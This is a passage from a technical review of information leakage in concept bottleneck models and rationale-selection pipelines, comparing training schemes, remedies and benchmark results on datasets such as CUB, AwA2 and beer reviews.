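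On the birds, Park and colleagues' joint model predicted 92.4% of concepts correctly, and their other two models predicted 96.5%. Koh and colleagues found the opposite ranking on the same dataset, also with an Inception v3 encoder and a linear head. Park and colleagues trained the joint model at a tenth of the learning rate they used for the others, and the balance between the losses may also have differed. Joint training therefore does not always produce the low concept error of Koh and colleagues' joint model.

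*Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* reports accuracies of 69.87% for its ordinary sequential bird model and 70.38% for its ordinary independent one, both using the official CUB split into training and test photographs. But the paper describes the independent model only as "trained individually for each bottleneck size", so it is unclear whether the head was trained on true concepts. The paper also has no ordinary joint model with 112 concepts to compare them with.

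A better comparison in the same paper uses its own nested design. With all 112 concepts, the joint version reached 73.20% accuracy and a version whose encoder was trained first and then frozen reached 73.75%, so separate training did not lower accuracy. With the head that uses only 16 concepts, the sequential version led by more, at 72.09% against 63.24%. Training several heads at once may have held the joint version back, but an ordinary joint model built for 16 concepts also reached only 65.84%.

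These are the comparisons that keep the architecture the same, as percentages of correct answers:

| Comparison | Independent | Sequential | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues, CUB | 76.0 | 75.7 | 80.1 |
| Park and colleagues, AwA2 | 86.45 | – | 88.8 |
| *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, nested design, CUB | – | 73.75 | 73.20 |
| Saralajew and colleagues, patch encoder, CUB | – | 42.8 | 55.0 |

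Comparing a joint model from one paper with a sequential model from another is much less reliable. Zhang and colleagues reached 76.46% on CUB with a sequential model and a linear head. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022) reports a sequential error of 0.24, or an accuracy of about 76%, close to the original result. The ordinary sequential model in the Matryoshka paper scored more than 6 points below both. Differences in implementation can thus change accuracy by more than the 4 points gained from joint training in the original benchmark.

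The names of the schemes can also be misleading. In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025), an "independent" model has a head that learns from the original image features instead of the concepts. This head has no bottleneck, so its accuracy can't be used to measure how much accuracy is lost through independent training in the sense used here.

### When the concept labels are wrong

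Separate training depends more on the quality of the concept labels than joint training does. Park and colleagues tested this by randomly corrupting up to 40% of the labels, and found that errors in the concept labels caused nearly all the damage. At 40% corruption, the independent model's accuracy on AwA2 fell from 86.45% to 41.85%, while the joint model's fell only from 88.8% to 81.7%. On the bird dataset, the independent model's accuracy fell from 74.3% to 4.0%.

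Independent training uses the concept labels to train both the encoder and the head, so wrong labels harm both. Correcting the concept predictions afterwards can't fully repair this. With every concept corrected, the independent bird model's accuracy was 99.8% after training on clean labels but 53.1% after training on labels with 40% noise.

The joint encoder can still learn from the task labels, which explains why its task accuracy held up even though its concept accuracy fell. On AwA2 at the highest noise rate, its concept predictions were right only 57.4% of the time, against 75.3% for the independent model. Yes-or-no answers that are barely better than chance can't easily explain the joint model's 81.7% accuracy in classifying 50 kinds of animal, so the concept scores were probably carrying a good deal of other information to the head.

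## Training together while limiting what the intermediate carries

Joint training gets part of its accuracy from concept scores that carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. Several groups have tried to keep the accuracy while controlling where the extra information goes. Some give it a separate place in the intermediate, some penalise it, and some use it only for inputs where the concepts aren't enough to predict the output. Others accept it as long as the head still responds well when a person corrects a concept.

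### Hard concepts with a side channel

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, starts from a hard model, whose head learns only from true yes-or-no concepts. At test time, the model draws 200 yes-or-no lists from its predicted probabilities instead of rounding them, runs the head on each list and averages the answers. For example, a probability of 0.7 for a wing concept becomes "yes" in about 140 of the lists. The head never receives the 0.7 itself, so it can't learn that 0.70 goes with one species and 0.72 with another.

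When the concepts leave out something the task needs, the researchers add a side channel: extra yes-or-no values without names, 100 of them for the birds. The loss for one photograph is then

−log p(c|x) − log E_z[ p(y|c,z) ]

Here z stands for the side-channel values, and E_z is the average over random draws of z. The encoder makes these draws with probabilities that depend on the photograph. In training, the head receives the *true* concepts c alongside z. Changing the predicted wing score therefore has no effect on the task term, and the encoder can reduce that term only by putting useful information into z. No gradient can pass through a random yes-or-no draw, so the training method samples several draws and raises the probability of those for which the head gave the correct label a higher probability.

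The same network produces the named and unnamed values, so the task still affects the features the encoder uses to predict the wings. But making a wing score also depend on the tail no longer lowers the task loss.

A user can also switch the side channel off. Havasi and colleagues train a small extra network to guess z from the concepts alone, and the head can use this guess in place of the real z. Comparing the model's performance with the real and the guessed values gives an estimate of how complete the concept set is:

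completeness = I(Y;C) / I(Y;C,X)

In the earlier example of four equally common species, the wings alone supply 1 of the 2 bits that the wings and a clear photograph supply together, so completeness is 0.5.

They tested this on the birds and on hospital records, where the task was to predict an early warning score from 0 to 15 using 22 concepts such as "severe fever". With some of the concepts removed, the side channel raised a hard model's accuracy to that of a soft joint model. Switching the side channel off lowered accuracy to that of a hard model without one. Corrections still worked, although bird models trained on only one or two groups of related concepts responded less well to them.

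The side channel moves unexplained information out of the named concepts without reducing the amount of it. The channel's hundred yes-or-no values can hold up to 100 bits, and identifying the species takes only 7.6, so nothing in the design stops the channel from carrying the answer outright. The completeness score gives some warning, because it's low when the predictions depend heavily on the channel.

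### Predicting the concepts in sequence

A hard model can lose accuracy even when its concept set is complete, because the usual encoder predicts each concept separately. For example, the bird in one of the blurred photographs described earlier could have both black wings and a hooked beak, or neither, but not just one of them. Lists drawn from separate probabilities contain all four combinations equally often, so half of the lists describe a bird the photograph could not show.

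Havasi and colleagues therefore use autoregressive prediction, in which the model predicts the concepts one at a time from the photograph and the values already drawn. For the blurred photograph, the model draws "yes" or "no" for black wings with equal probability, then gives the beak the same value. Only the two possible birds remain, so the model has recovered the lost bit without changing what either concept means.

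Corrections take an extra step, because correcting a concept drawn late should also affect the concepts drawn before it. The model draws its lists with the corrected value fixed, then weights each list by how probable that value was given the earlier concepts. If a person confirms the hooked beak, lists that began with "no black wings" get a weight of zero, so only lists with black wings still count.

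The table gives percentages on the full concept sets. The concepts count as correct only when the entire list is right.

| Model | Hospital: all concepts | Hospital: score | Birds: all concepts | Birds: species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7 | 45.9 | 48.1 | 72.8 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 35.6 | 48.0 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 0.1 | 82.1 |
| Hard | 38.7 | 46.6 | 68.0 | 79.5 |
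| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0 | 48.5 | 81.4 | 81.7 |

The autoregressive model came within a point of the best joint model on the bird dataset and beat it on the hospital records. When the researchers supplied true concepts, the autoregressive model did best on both datasets, while the soft sequential and joint models got worse.

The bird comparison somewhat overstates the hard models' advantage. By definition, a soft independent model and an ordinary hard one have encoders trained in the same way, yet their concept accuracy, which is identical on the hospital records, differs by 20 points on the birds. The researchers trained the hard bird models for 150 passes through the data and the soft ones for only 60, which probably explains much of the gap. The hard bird models also had a two-layer head, while the soft ones had a linear one. The hospital figures are the better guide, and they show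 a gain of about 2 points on both measures from autoregressive prediction.

The main drawback is the extra computation. According to the reported times, training the autoregressive bird model took about five times as long as training a soft one. On the hospital records, the autoregressive model took about seven times as long, and about nineteen times as long with the side channel added.

Hard concepts stop the encoder from using any code that the head would have to learn, but averaging over draws still lets the probabilities influence the answer. In the earlier example of the concept "singing", the encoder outputs 0.6 for one species and 0.4 for the other. The head has learned that the first species makes up 60% of singing birds and 40% of the rest. For a bird of the first species, the averaged probability of that species is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The model therefore nearly always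 picks the right species, using information that the true concept doesn't contain.

### A penalty on surplus information

Almudévar and colleagues, who argued that the usual losses never push a concept's representation to be minimal, add a loss that does. In their minimal concept bottleneck model, the encoder outputs a number m for black wings, and the model adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 before passing it on. The penalty is the squared distance between m and a fixed target, which is 3 for birds with black wings and −3 for the others:

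loss = task loss + β × concept loss + γ × ½(m − target)²

The loss includes one such penalty for each concept.

The noise is essential because without it, even a tiny gap between the encoder's outputs could identify the species, which is why no value of λ was certain to stop the leak earlier. Suppose the encoder outputs 3 + a for one of the two black-winged species that differ only in their tails, and 3 − a for the other. The penalty is then γa²/2. With noise, the number can carry at most a²/2 nats about the species. When a is 0.1, a head could predict the right species only 54% of the time. The leak therefore lowers the task loss by at most a²/2 but adds a penalty of γa²/2, so with the losses on these scales, it always raises the total loss when γ exceeds 1.

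This works less well when the photograph doesn't show the concept clearly. If black wings are 90% likely, the average penalty is lowest at 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 2.4. The number still varies with how clear the evidence is, and that variation can carry information about the label.

The researchers also ran their test of unlisted properties, described earlier, on models with the penalty. The table compares an ordinary joint model with one under the strongest penalty. It gives the percentage of the uncertainty about task-relevant unlisted properties that the intermediate removed, and the task accuracy:

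| Dataset | Unlisted information, ordinary | Unlisted information, penalised | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| CUB | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| AwA2 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

On the two sets of generated images, every model predicted the concepts perfectly, and the penalty removed all of the measured surplus. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday photographs, concept accuracy was about 85% and the penalty removed almost none of the surplus. Almudévar and colleagues attribute the remaining surplus to the encoder's limits on varied images, which is consistent with the effect of doubtful concepts.

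The large falls in accuracy come mostly from the missing concepts. Models that passed on only yes-or-no concepts reached 24.2% on MPI3D and 29.7% on Shapes3D, almost the same as the penalised models. Concept accuracy dropped by at most half a percentage point.

A weaker penalty can make leakage look smaller than it is. On Shapes3D, it cut the measured surplus from 18.1% to 2.5%, but task accuracy stayed at 100%. The concepts alone allow only about 30%. The encoder was probably passing on the label itself, the object's shape, which would largely go undetected when measuring wall and floor colours.

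In practice nobody has labels for the unlisted properties, so the researchers suggest choosing γ using proxies such as the Oracle Impurity Score, which measures how well small networks can predict one concept from another's representation. Parisini and colleagues found that this score was well above zero even for hard models and varied a lot across repeated measurements. A simpler check is to compare the model's task accuracy with that of a flexible head trained on the true concepts, since a model that does clearly better must be leaking.

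The fixed targets also solve a problem with corrections. A person who confirms black wings sets the number to 3 instead of using a percentile from the training data. On CIFAR-10, CUB and AwA2, ordinary joint models sometimes made more errors after many corrections, while penalised models improved.

### Confining leakage to branches of a tree

Some birds are easy to identify from their concepts, so leakage doesn't help classify them. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Ragkousis and Parbhoo, 2024) uses a decision tree as the head so that the model relies on soft scores only where the true concepts are not enough to predict the label.

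They first train an encoder to predict the concepts and, separately, a tree on the true concepts. The tree splits the training birds with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the wings are black, and each path ends in a leaf that holds a group of birds. Splitting stops when no question helps or when the groups would become too small.

Next, they take the birds in each leaf and replace the true values of the concepts on that path with the encoder's probabilities. All birds in the leaf share the same true values for those concepts, so those values can't separate them further. If a new tree, with the same minimum group size, can split the leaf by testing whether a probability exceeds some threshold, the split must rely on surplus information. The researchers attach these small trees to the original one and don't change the other leaves.

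The drop in entropy at a split estimates the leak. Suppose a leaf holds 50 birds each of two species, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. A threshold divides them into two groups of 50, each with 45 birds of one species and 5 of the other. The uncertainty within each group is about 0.47 bits, so the split used about 0.53 bits of leaked information. A tree that searches many thresholds will often find a small drop by chance, so a gain of a few thousandths of a bit is weak evidence of a leak.

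People can read the resulting rules. In one bird model, the listed concepts weren't enough to distinguish red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. The extra split separated them by whether the probability of a solid breast pattern was below 70%. A user who distrusts that rule can stop at the original leaf and take the more common species there as the prediction.

The method also allows a direct comparison of joint and sequential leakage, because the same tree can take its probabilities from either kind of encoder. On a small task with the handwritten digits 6, 8 and 9, the concepts were measurements such as length and thickness, and the tree had fifteen paths. The sequential encoder's probabilities extended three of the paths, and the joint encoder's extended six. On one path that both extended, the sequential split gained 0.230 bits and raised accuracy from 44.9% to 57.7%, while the joint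 split gained 0.968 bits and raised it to 80.7%.

Confining leakage loses much of the accuracy gained from unrestricted leakage. On CUB with 45 concepts, a hard tree reached 46.5% accuracy, and a tree that could use soft scores anywhere reached 55.6%. The confined sequential version reached 47.4%, about a tenth of the available gain. With a joint encoder, the confined tree reached 56.6%, but the task gradient had already shaped that encoder's scores. The tree limits where the head uses leaked information but does not change the scores.

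### A vector for each concept

Concept embedding models, which date from 2022, go in the opposite direction and give each concept more room. For black wings, the encoder produces two vectors, lists of perhaps 16 numbers each. One is for the case that the wings are black and the other for the case that they aren't. From the two vectors the model computes a probability p, and it passes the head a mixture:

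v = p × v⁺ + (1 − p) × v⁻

A person who confirms black wings sets the probability p to 1, so the head receives only v⁺. Training is joint and includes random interventions, in which each probability has a fixed chance, such as 25%, of being replaced by the true value. The head is therefore also trained on corrected concepts.

The concept loss acts on p, while the head takes v as input. Both vectors are computed from the photograph and can contain almost any information about it, as long as p is right. A correction selects between the vectors but doesn't remove information from either. According to Parisini and colleagues, removing up to 90% of the CUB concepts in the original experiments barely changed species accuracy. In their own experiments, accuracy followed how much information about the label the vectors contained and had no clear relation to concept accuracy.

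Parisini and colleagues also tested stronger concept supervision, using a larger λ and more frequent random interventions. The leakage scores of the probabilities fell, as they do in ordinary joint models, but each vector contained more information about the other concepts. They conclude that the leaked information moves from the probabilities into the vectors. Checking only the probabilities would therefore wrongly suggest that leakage was decreasing.

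The measurements show one quantity falling and another rising, but they don't track whether the same information moved from one place to the other. The researchers also couldn't subtract what the true concepts reveal about each other, because estimates for vectors aren't comparable with estimates for single values. When concepts in a dataset are related, a vector that captures its own concept better should also reveal more about the others, so part of the rise may be legitimate.

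Random interventions can create their own leak. In training, a correction always selects the vector that matches the truth. An encoder that recognises a crow can therefore encode "crow" in the vector for black wings and leave the other vector vague. Confirming black wings then improves the answer mainly because the chosen vector encodes the species. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage. They found it on CUB and on the three-number problem, where it grew with λ and the frequency of interventions, and found none on their other three datasets.

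### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, who helped develop concept embedding models, argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. He expects most concept sets to be incomplete, so he thinks an accurate model needs some way to carry the missing information. Carrying it is a problem only if doing so interferes with the use of the named concepts.

He calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. Split each concept's representation into a part C̄ᵢ that a correction replaces and a residual Rᵢ that it leaves alone, and write R for all the residuals together. The conditions are

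I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C)

I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ)

where the subscript −i means all the other concepts. Under the first condition, which he calls sufficiency, the residuals supply everything that the photograph adds to the true concepts. Under the other, localisation, the replaceable part tells the head as much about the label as the true concept would. If an animal classifier lacks the concept "scales", its residuals should carry the scales. They shouldn't also carry the number of legs when that is a listed concept, because correcting the legs would then change nothing.

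To encourage this, he adds a loss that is low when the model predicts well with every concept corrected:

L_int = average of L_Y( f(g(x | all concepts set to their true values)), y )

With a flexible enough head, minimising this loss makes the residuals as informative as possible about what the true concepts leave undetermined, which is the sufficiency condition. It doesn't guarantee localisation, because a residual that encoded the species would also bring L_int to zero, and the head could then ignore the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that training will avoid this because networks tend to find simple solutions first, and reading the true concept values from their known positions is easier than encoding the same information again elsewhere.

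In an ordinary CBM, setting every score to its true value replaces everything the head receives from the photograph, so L_int becomes L_Y(f(c), y), the loss of an independent head. As the weight λ_int on L_int grows without limit, the head approaches the one that independent training would produce. But if the ordinary task loss stays in place, only the head matches independent training, because the gradient of that loss still reaches the encoder through the head, as in the frozen-head remedy discussed earlier.

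In one of his experiments, which used only 9 of AwA2's 85 concepts, joint models with a single score per concept and a strong L_int were more accurate than independent models. But the joint models lost accuracy as soon as someone began correcting concepts, because each correction overwrote a score that carried extra information.

His main test used CUB with 22 concepts. The leaky model was the hybrid mentioned earlier, with 500 unlabelled numbers beside its concept scores, trained with λ_int at 5. It identified 73.31% of the birds, against 47.61% for an independent model whose concept predictions were about equally good. The hybrid also responded well to corrections, and after several it was more accurate than the independent model with all 22 concepts corrected.

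He then compared the two linear heads by listing the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid and the independent model shared 4.31 of the five, close to the 4.45 shared by two independent models trained from different random starts. A hybrid trained without L_int shared 2.01 with the independent model. By this measure, L_int makes a leaky head weigh concepts much as a non-leaky one does.

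Espinosa Zarlenga trained a network with L_int but no concept loss, overwriting each of 22 units in the last hidden layer with the value of a different concept. The network learned to respond to corrections, and the units came to predict their concepts with an average ROC-AUC of 80.79%.

He grants that leakage can do harm. With 22 concepts, several leaky models hardly responded to corrections, including joint models that passed logits on, large hybrids, and concept embedding models trained without random interventions. Adding the loss L_int made all of these responsive, and it lengthened training for concept embedding models by only about 10%.

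If a hospital has labels for only some of the relevant concepts, these results make the independent model hard to justify on practical grounds. It would make many more errors, with no compensating benefit on the standard measures.

### What a good response to corrections can show

Parisini and colleagues argue that doing well on those measures doesn't show that leakage is absent. If accuracy falls when a person supplies the true concepts, the model was relying on something else, but a rise shows only that the concepts matter to the head, which may also use other information. With vector representations, the leakier model may even respond better to corrections. L_int makes the test even weaker because it trains models to do well when concepts are corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga also chose λ_int by how well models responded to corrections on validation data.

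The comparison of weights has a similar gap. If the concepts lie between 0 and 1, five concept weights of 2 can add at most 10 to a species' score. Five hundred unlabelled numbers in the same range, with weights of 0.1, can add as much as 50, yet none of their weights would be among the five largest. The hybrid's concept predictions were no better than the independent model's, so they don't explain its lead of about 26 points. Removing the unlabelled numbers and measuring the loss in accuracy would show how much the answers depend on them.

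Espinosa Zarlenga doesn't deny that the hybrid uses information outside its concepts. He and Parisini and colleagues disagree largely about what "interpretable" means. Parisini and colleagues call a model interpretable when its output can be traced uniquely to the levels of meaningful concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga objects that the field has no agreed, measurable definition, so he relies on the usual proxies: accurate concepts, sensible weights, and answers that respond to corrections as an expert's would.

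If two birds have identical concept lists, a hard model has to give them the same species, and a user can work out why from the list. The hybrid can give them different species and be right both times, but a user can't tell from the list what separated them. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete concept set, and that a partial explanation is still useful. That is true of explaining the correct label, but the hard model's own answer still follows entirely from its concepts, even when the answer is wrong.

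The two sides also disagree about what to do when the concept set is incomplete. If even flexible heads predict poorly from the true concepts and nobody can label more concepts, Parisini and colleagues conclude that the task isn't suited to a concept-based model with that dataset. They are thinking of high-risk uses such as medicine, where a doctor can't supervise a decision that rests on hidden information. Espinosa Zarlenga thinks this would rule out concept-based models for most real tasks, and he cites user studies in which people put accuracy ahead of interpretability. His position suits someone who wants to correct a model's mistakes, but it is much less helpful for checking the reasons for a decision.

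### Leaky models on unfamiliar inputs

The choice also matters when inputs change after training. Suppose a clinic buys a new x-ray machine whose images look different. In a hybrid or a concept embedding model, a radiologist can correct all ten concepts, but the residual still comes from the unfamiliar image and can make the answer wrong. An independent model receives only those ten corrected values, so its answer is as good as it was on the old machine.

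*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) studies concept corrections under such shifts. Espinosa Zarlenga cites it for the claim that leakage can severely weaken a model's response to corrections when the inputs change. The model proposed in the paper, MixCEM, keeps the residual separate from the concept representation and randomly switches the residual off during training, which should make the head less dependent on it.

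Espinosa Zarlenga, who defends benign leakage, accepts this concern as legitimate but adds that it isn't specific to concept models, since all deep networks can learn shortcuts that fail on other data. However, a residual gives such shortcuts a direct path to the head, which they don't have when the head receives only corrected yes-or-no concepts.

The shuffled-background test by Koh and colleagues offers a little evidence on ordinary concept scores. The joint model lost its lead and did no worse than the independent one, but Koh and colleagues did not correct any concepts in that test. The experiments on benign leakage used test photographs of the same kind as the training photographs. Repeating the 22-concept comparison on shifted photographs, with all the true concepts supplied, would show how much of the hybrid's advantage remains.

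## Text pipelines in which one model selects words for another

Many text systems don't give the encoder a training target separate from the task, as concept labels would. In a select-then-predict system, a selector (the encoder) picks a few words from a document as the reason for the answer, and a predictor (the head) has to answer from those words alone. The selected words, called the rationale, are the intermediate, and their stated meaning is that they justify the answer.

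By design, the predictor never reads the words the selector leaves out. But the selector reads the whole document, so its choice of words can depend on all of it.

### Training through a discrete choice

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained such a system on beer reviews whose writers had also rated each beer's look, smell and palate. Let x be the review, y the rating on a scale from 0 to 1, and f the predictor. Let z_t be 1 if the selector picks word t and 0 if it doesn't. The cost of a selection is

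cost = (f(z, x) − y)² + λ₁ Σ z_t + λ₂ Σ |z_t − z_{t−1}|

The first term is the error in the predicted rating. The λ₁ term penalises the number of selected words, which keeps the rationale short. The λ₂ term penalises switches between selected and unselected words, which favours phrases over scattered words. Joint training minimises the average loss over the selector's likely selections.

Each pick is a yes-or-no draw, so Lei and colleagues train the selector by sampling, as with the side channel described earlier. They draw a few selections for each review and shift the selector's probabilities toward those with lower loss. If "thick tan head" leads to a more accurate predicted rating than "poured into a", the selector becomes more likely to pick "thick tan head". The predictor learns from the same draws by ordinary gradient descent. Some later systems replace the draw with a smooth approximation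 during training so that the gradient can reach the selector.

No term in the loss compares the selected words with those a person would have marked. In the notation of concept models, λ is 0, and the only other constraints are on the selection's length and continuity.

The early results were still good. Lei and colleagues used 994 reviews annotated by people to check whether the selected words came from sentences about the right aspect of the beer. For look, 96.3% of the words did, compared with 80.6% for a model that chose words by attention, the weight a network gives to each word. Lei's selector scored 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate. But this measure can't detect every code, because a selector that signalled the rating with arbitrary words from the right sentence would score 100%.

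### A code made of punctuation

Suppose one review reads "Clear amber, with a thick tan head." and another reads "Murky, flat and grey." Both contain a comma and a full stop. A jointly trained selector could decide whether each review is positive, then pick the full stop if it is and the comma if it isn't. The predictor only has to learn that a full stop goes with "positive". If the selector classifies every review correctly, the predictor is always right, even though the selected marks don't explain why a review is positive or negative.

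Yu and colleagues (2019) used these two marks in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* to illustrate what they call degeneration. The cost function even favours the code. With λ₁ at 0.0003 and λ₂ at 0.0006, which are among the values that Lei and colleagues used, the penalty is 0.0021 for selecting "thick tan head" and at most 0.0015 for selecting a single punctuation mark.

The selector's choice of the full stop gives 1 bit of information about a review's rating, although the presence of a full stop gives none. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) uses this difference to define label leakage. A selector has label leakage if knowing that it made the selection changes the probability of the label. Unlike CTL, this definition doesn't require a single correct rationale.

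The definition is strict. Suppose 80% of the reviews containing "gross" are negative and the rest contain phrases like "not gross at all". A selector that picks "gross" only in the negative reviews leaks, even though most people would accept the word as a reason for the negative label.

If the predictor receives blanks in place of the hidden words, the positions of the selected words can carry far more information than the 1 bit needed to encode a positive or negative label. In a beer review of average length, 145 words, the position of one selected word can carry 7.2 bits, and the choice of 14 words can carry about 63 bits.

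### Codes in beer reviews

Yu and colleagues (2019) found a degenerate case in practice that was less tidy than the punctuation example. They trained Lei and colleagues' system to classify descriptions of a beer's appearance as positive or negative while selecting at most about 20% of the words. It tended to select colour words. For a beer with "a huge tan head" and "thick lacing", it selected only "dark-brown/black color". Most of these descriptions open with a colour, so the selector could use some colours to signal "positive" and others to signal "negative".

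The system got 76.4% of new reviews right, compared with 82.3% for a model that read the full text, so this code had partly fitted peculiarities of the training reviews.

In another experiment, Yu and colleagues (2019) gave the selector an extra step: it first predicted the label from the full text and then chose words with that prediction as an input. To see how much evidence each selector left behind, they trained a separate model on the *unselected* words. The selectors picked eight words on average, and a model reading everything was right 87.1% of the time:

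| How the words were selected | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from the remaining words |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Joint training | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Joint training, label predicted first | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Joint training with an adversary | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Both additions | 85.3% | 73.6% |

When the selector predicted the label before choosing words, its eight words worked nearly as well as the full text. But removing those words hurt performance less than removing eight random ones, so they can't have held much of the evidence. Most likely, the selector encoded the label in its choice of words.

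The adversary in the last two rows is a third model, trained to predict the label from the unselected words. The selector's loss rises if the adversary does nearly as well as the predictor. Hiding a code in punctuation then no longer works, because the real evidence is left among the words the adversary sees. With this penalty, the selector took more of the evidence, but accuracy fell by 1.7 points when the label was predicted first. The selector can still signal through its choice of which pieces of evidence to include.

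Yu and colleagues (2019) expect fewer codes when the target is a rating, as in the original 2016 work, because a rating gives the selector more detailed feedback than a yes-or-no label does.

### Classifying a digit from one pixel

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest demonstration, using images. L2X, a joint method, was trained on handwritten digits, with its selector allowed to reveal only one of 784 pixels. The predictor identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. The pixel's position can identify the digit, even though its value can't, if the selector always reveals one place for a 3 and another for a 7.

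Jethani and colleagues proved that the joint objective rewards encoding the label in the choice of features. If the input fully determines the label, there are no more classes than features, and every extra selected feature adds to the penalty, then the best solution selects at most one feature per input. An empty selection can also signal a label. One of their jointly trained models signalled some images of the digits 1 and 7 by selecting few pixels or none.

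To detect such codes, they trained an evaluator, EVAL-X, on images in which each pixel had been hidden or shown by a coin toss. It learned what pixels reveal about digits but never saw the selector's choices, so it couldn't learn a code. They then gave it the selected pixels:

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| L2X (joint) | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE (joint) | 93.1% | 50.3% |
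| BASE-X (joint) | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X (predictor trained separately) | 93.8% | 86.7% |

For L2X, the evaluator did about as well as guessing. REAL-X, the paper's own method, also trains its predictor on selections made by coin toss, and trains the selector to do well with that predictor. BASE-X is the same method with joint training, so the 30-point gap between the two comes closest to isolating the effect of joint training.

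In recognising an enlarged heart on chest x-rays, L2X fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% with the evaluator. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 x-rays without knowing which method had made them. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the joint methods ranged from 2.29 to 3.57.

Jethani and colleagues say that training the predictor separately prevents it from learning from the choice of features, which is right for codes the predictor would have to learn. But the selector still trains on the predictor's success, as in the frozen-head remedy for concept models, so it can favour pixels that push this particular predictor toward the right answer. This may partly explain the 7 points that REAL-X loses under the evaluator.

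A selector can also leave out a feature that determines which other features matter. In the REAL-X paper's medical example, a blood test for heart injury determines whether a heart scan or a chest x-ray matters more for predicting a patient's death. A jointly trained selector can omit the blood test, because its choice to show the scan already reveals the test result. On three synthetic tasks with such a deciding feature, the joint methods selected it for 24% to 62% of inputs, while REAL-X selected it every time. *Hide&Seek* (2026) extends the result to cases where the label depends only on whether a feature is above or below zero, and argues that L2X and INVASE can leak there too.

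### Why joint systems get stuck

A bad selection, once established, tends to persist. Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, explain this with a review of two sentences, of which the first is more informative. Their example assigns these losses to the selector and predictor together:

| | Predictor fitted to sentence 1 | Predictor fitted to sentence 2 |
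|---|---|---|
| Selector picks sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

If training starts with sentence 2, the loss is 2. Switching the selector to sentence 1, the better sentence, raises the loss to 10 because the predictor has not been trained on it. Refitting the predictor to sentence 1 while the selector still picks sentence 2 instead raises the loss to 20. Neither component can improve alone, although changing both would reduce the loss to 1.

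They trace the problem to the shape of the loss. Let π be the probability of picking sentence 1. For any fixed predictor, the average loss is a straight line in π:

loss = π × L₁ + (1 − π) × L₂

Here L₁ and L₂ are that predictor's losses on the two sentences. If the predictor is trained fully for each π, the loss at each π is the lowest value among many such lines. The resulting curve is concave, meaning it bends downward toward the ends, so both "always sentence 1" and "always sentence 2" can be low points.

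Interlocking can occur without leakage, since sentence 2 may be real but weaker evidence. But it can also hold an arbitrary code in place in the same way. Yu and colleagues (2021) add a second predictor that reads all the words with soft weights, which makes the loss less concave. *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) argues that this can't guarantee escape from interlocking.

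### FRESH, stage by stage

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, removed the joint training altogether. Their method, FRESH, has three stages:

1. A support model reads full documents and learns to predict the label. The only use of this model is to score how important each word is, either from its attention weights or from how strongly its output responds to small changes in the word.
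2. An extractor turns the scores into a selection. It takes either the highest-scoring words or the unbroken passage with the highest total, up to a fixed share of the document.
3. A new predictor trains on the extracted words alone and never receives the full text.

No signal passes from the last stage back to the earlier ones. Jain and colleagues compared FRESH with two joint systems on five English datasets, using versions of BERT, an early pretrained language model, for all of them. These are the macro F1 scores, which average F1 over the classes, for the better variant of each method:

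| Dataset | Share of text selected | Full text | Joint (Lei and colleagues) | Joint (Bastings and colleagues) | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Medical trial abstracts | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Whole film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | – | 0.94 |
| Questions about a passage | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

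Separate training did better on four of the five datasets, the opposite of what the original bird experiments found for concept models, partly because discrete selection makes joint training unstable. On the film-review sentences, five runs of the jointly trained system of Lei and colleagues scored between 0.47 and 0.84, and the best of them beat the best FRESH run, which scored 0.82. But on the medical abstracts, the whole film reviews and the passages, even its best runs scored below the FRESH average.

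The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to the joint systems. They often selected every word or none, so Jain and colleagues cut the selections to a fixed length at test time, and the joint predictors had not been trained on selections cut this way.

### Whether FRESH can still signal the label

FRESH trains its support model on the task label, so it isn't independent training in the sense used for concept models. The final predictor then trains on the extractor's actual output, as the head does in sequential training, and can learn any regularity in it.

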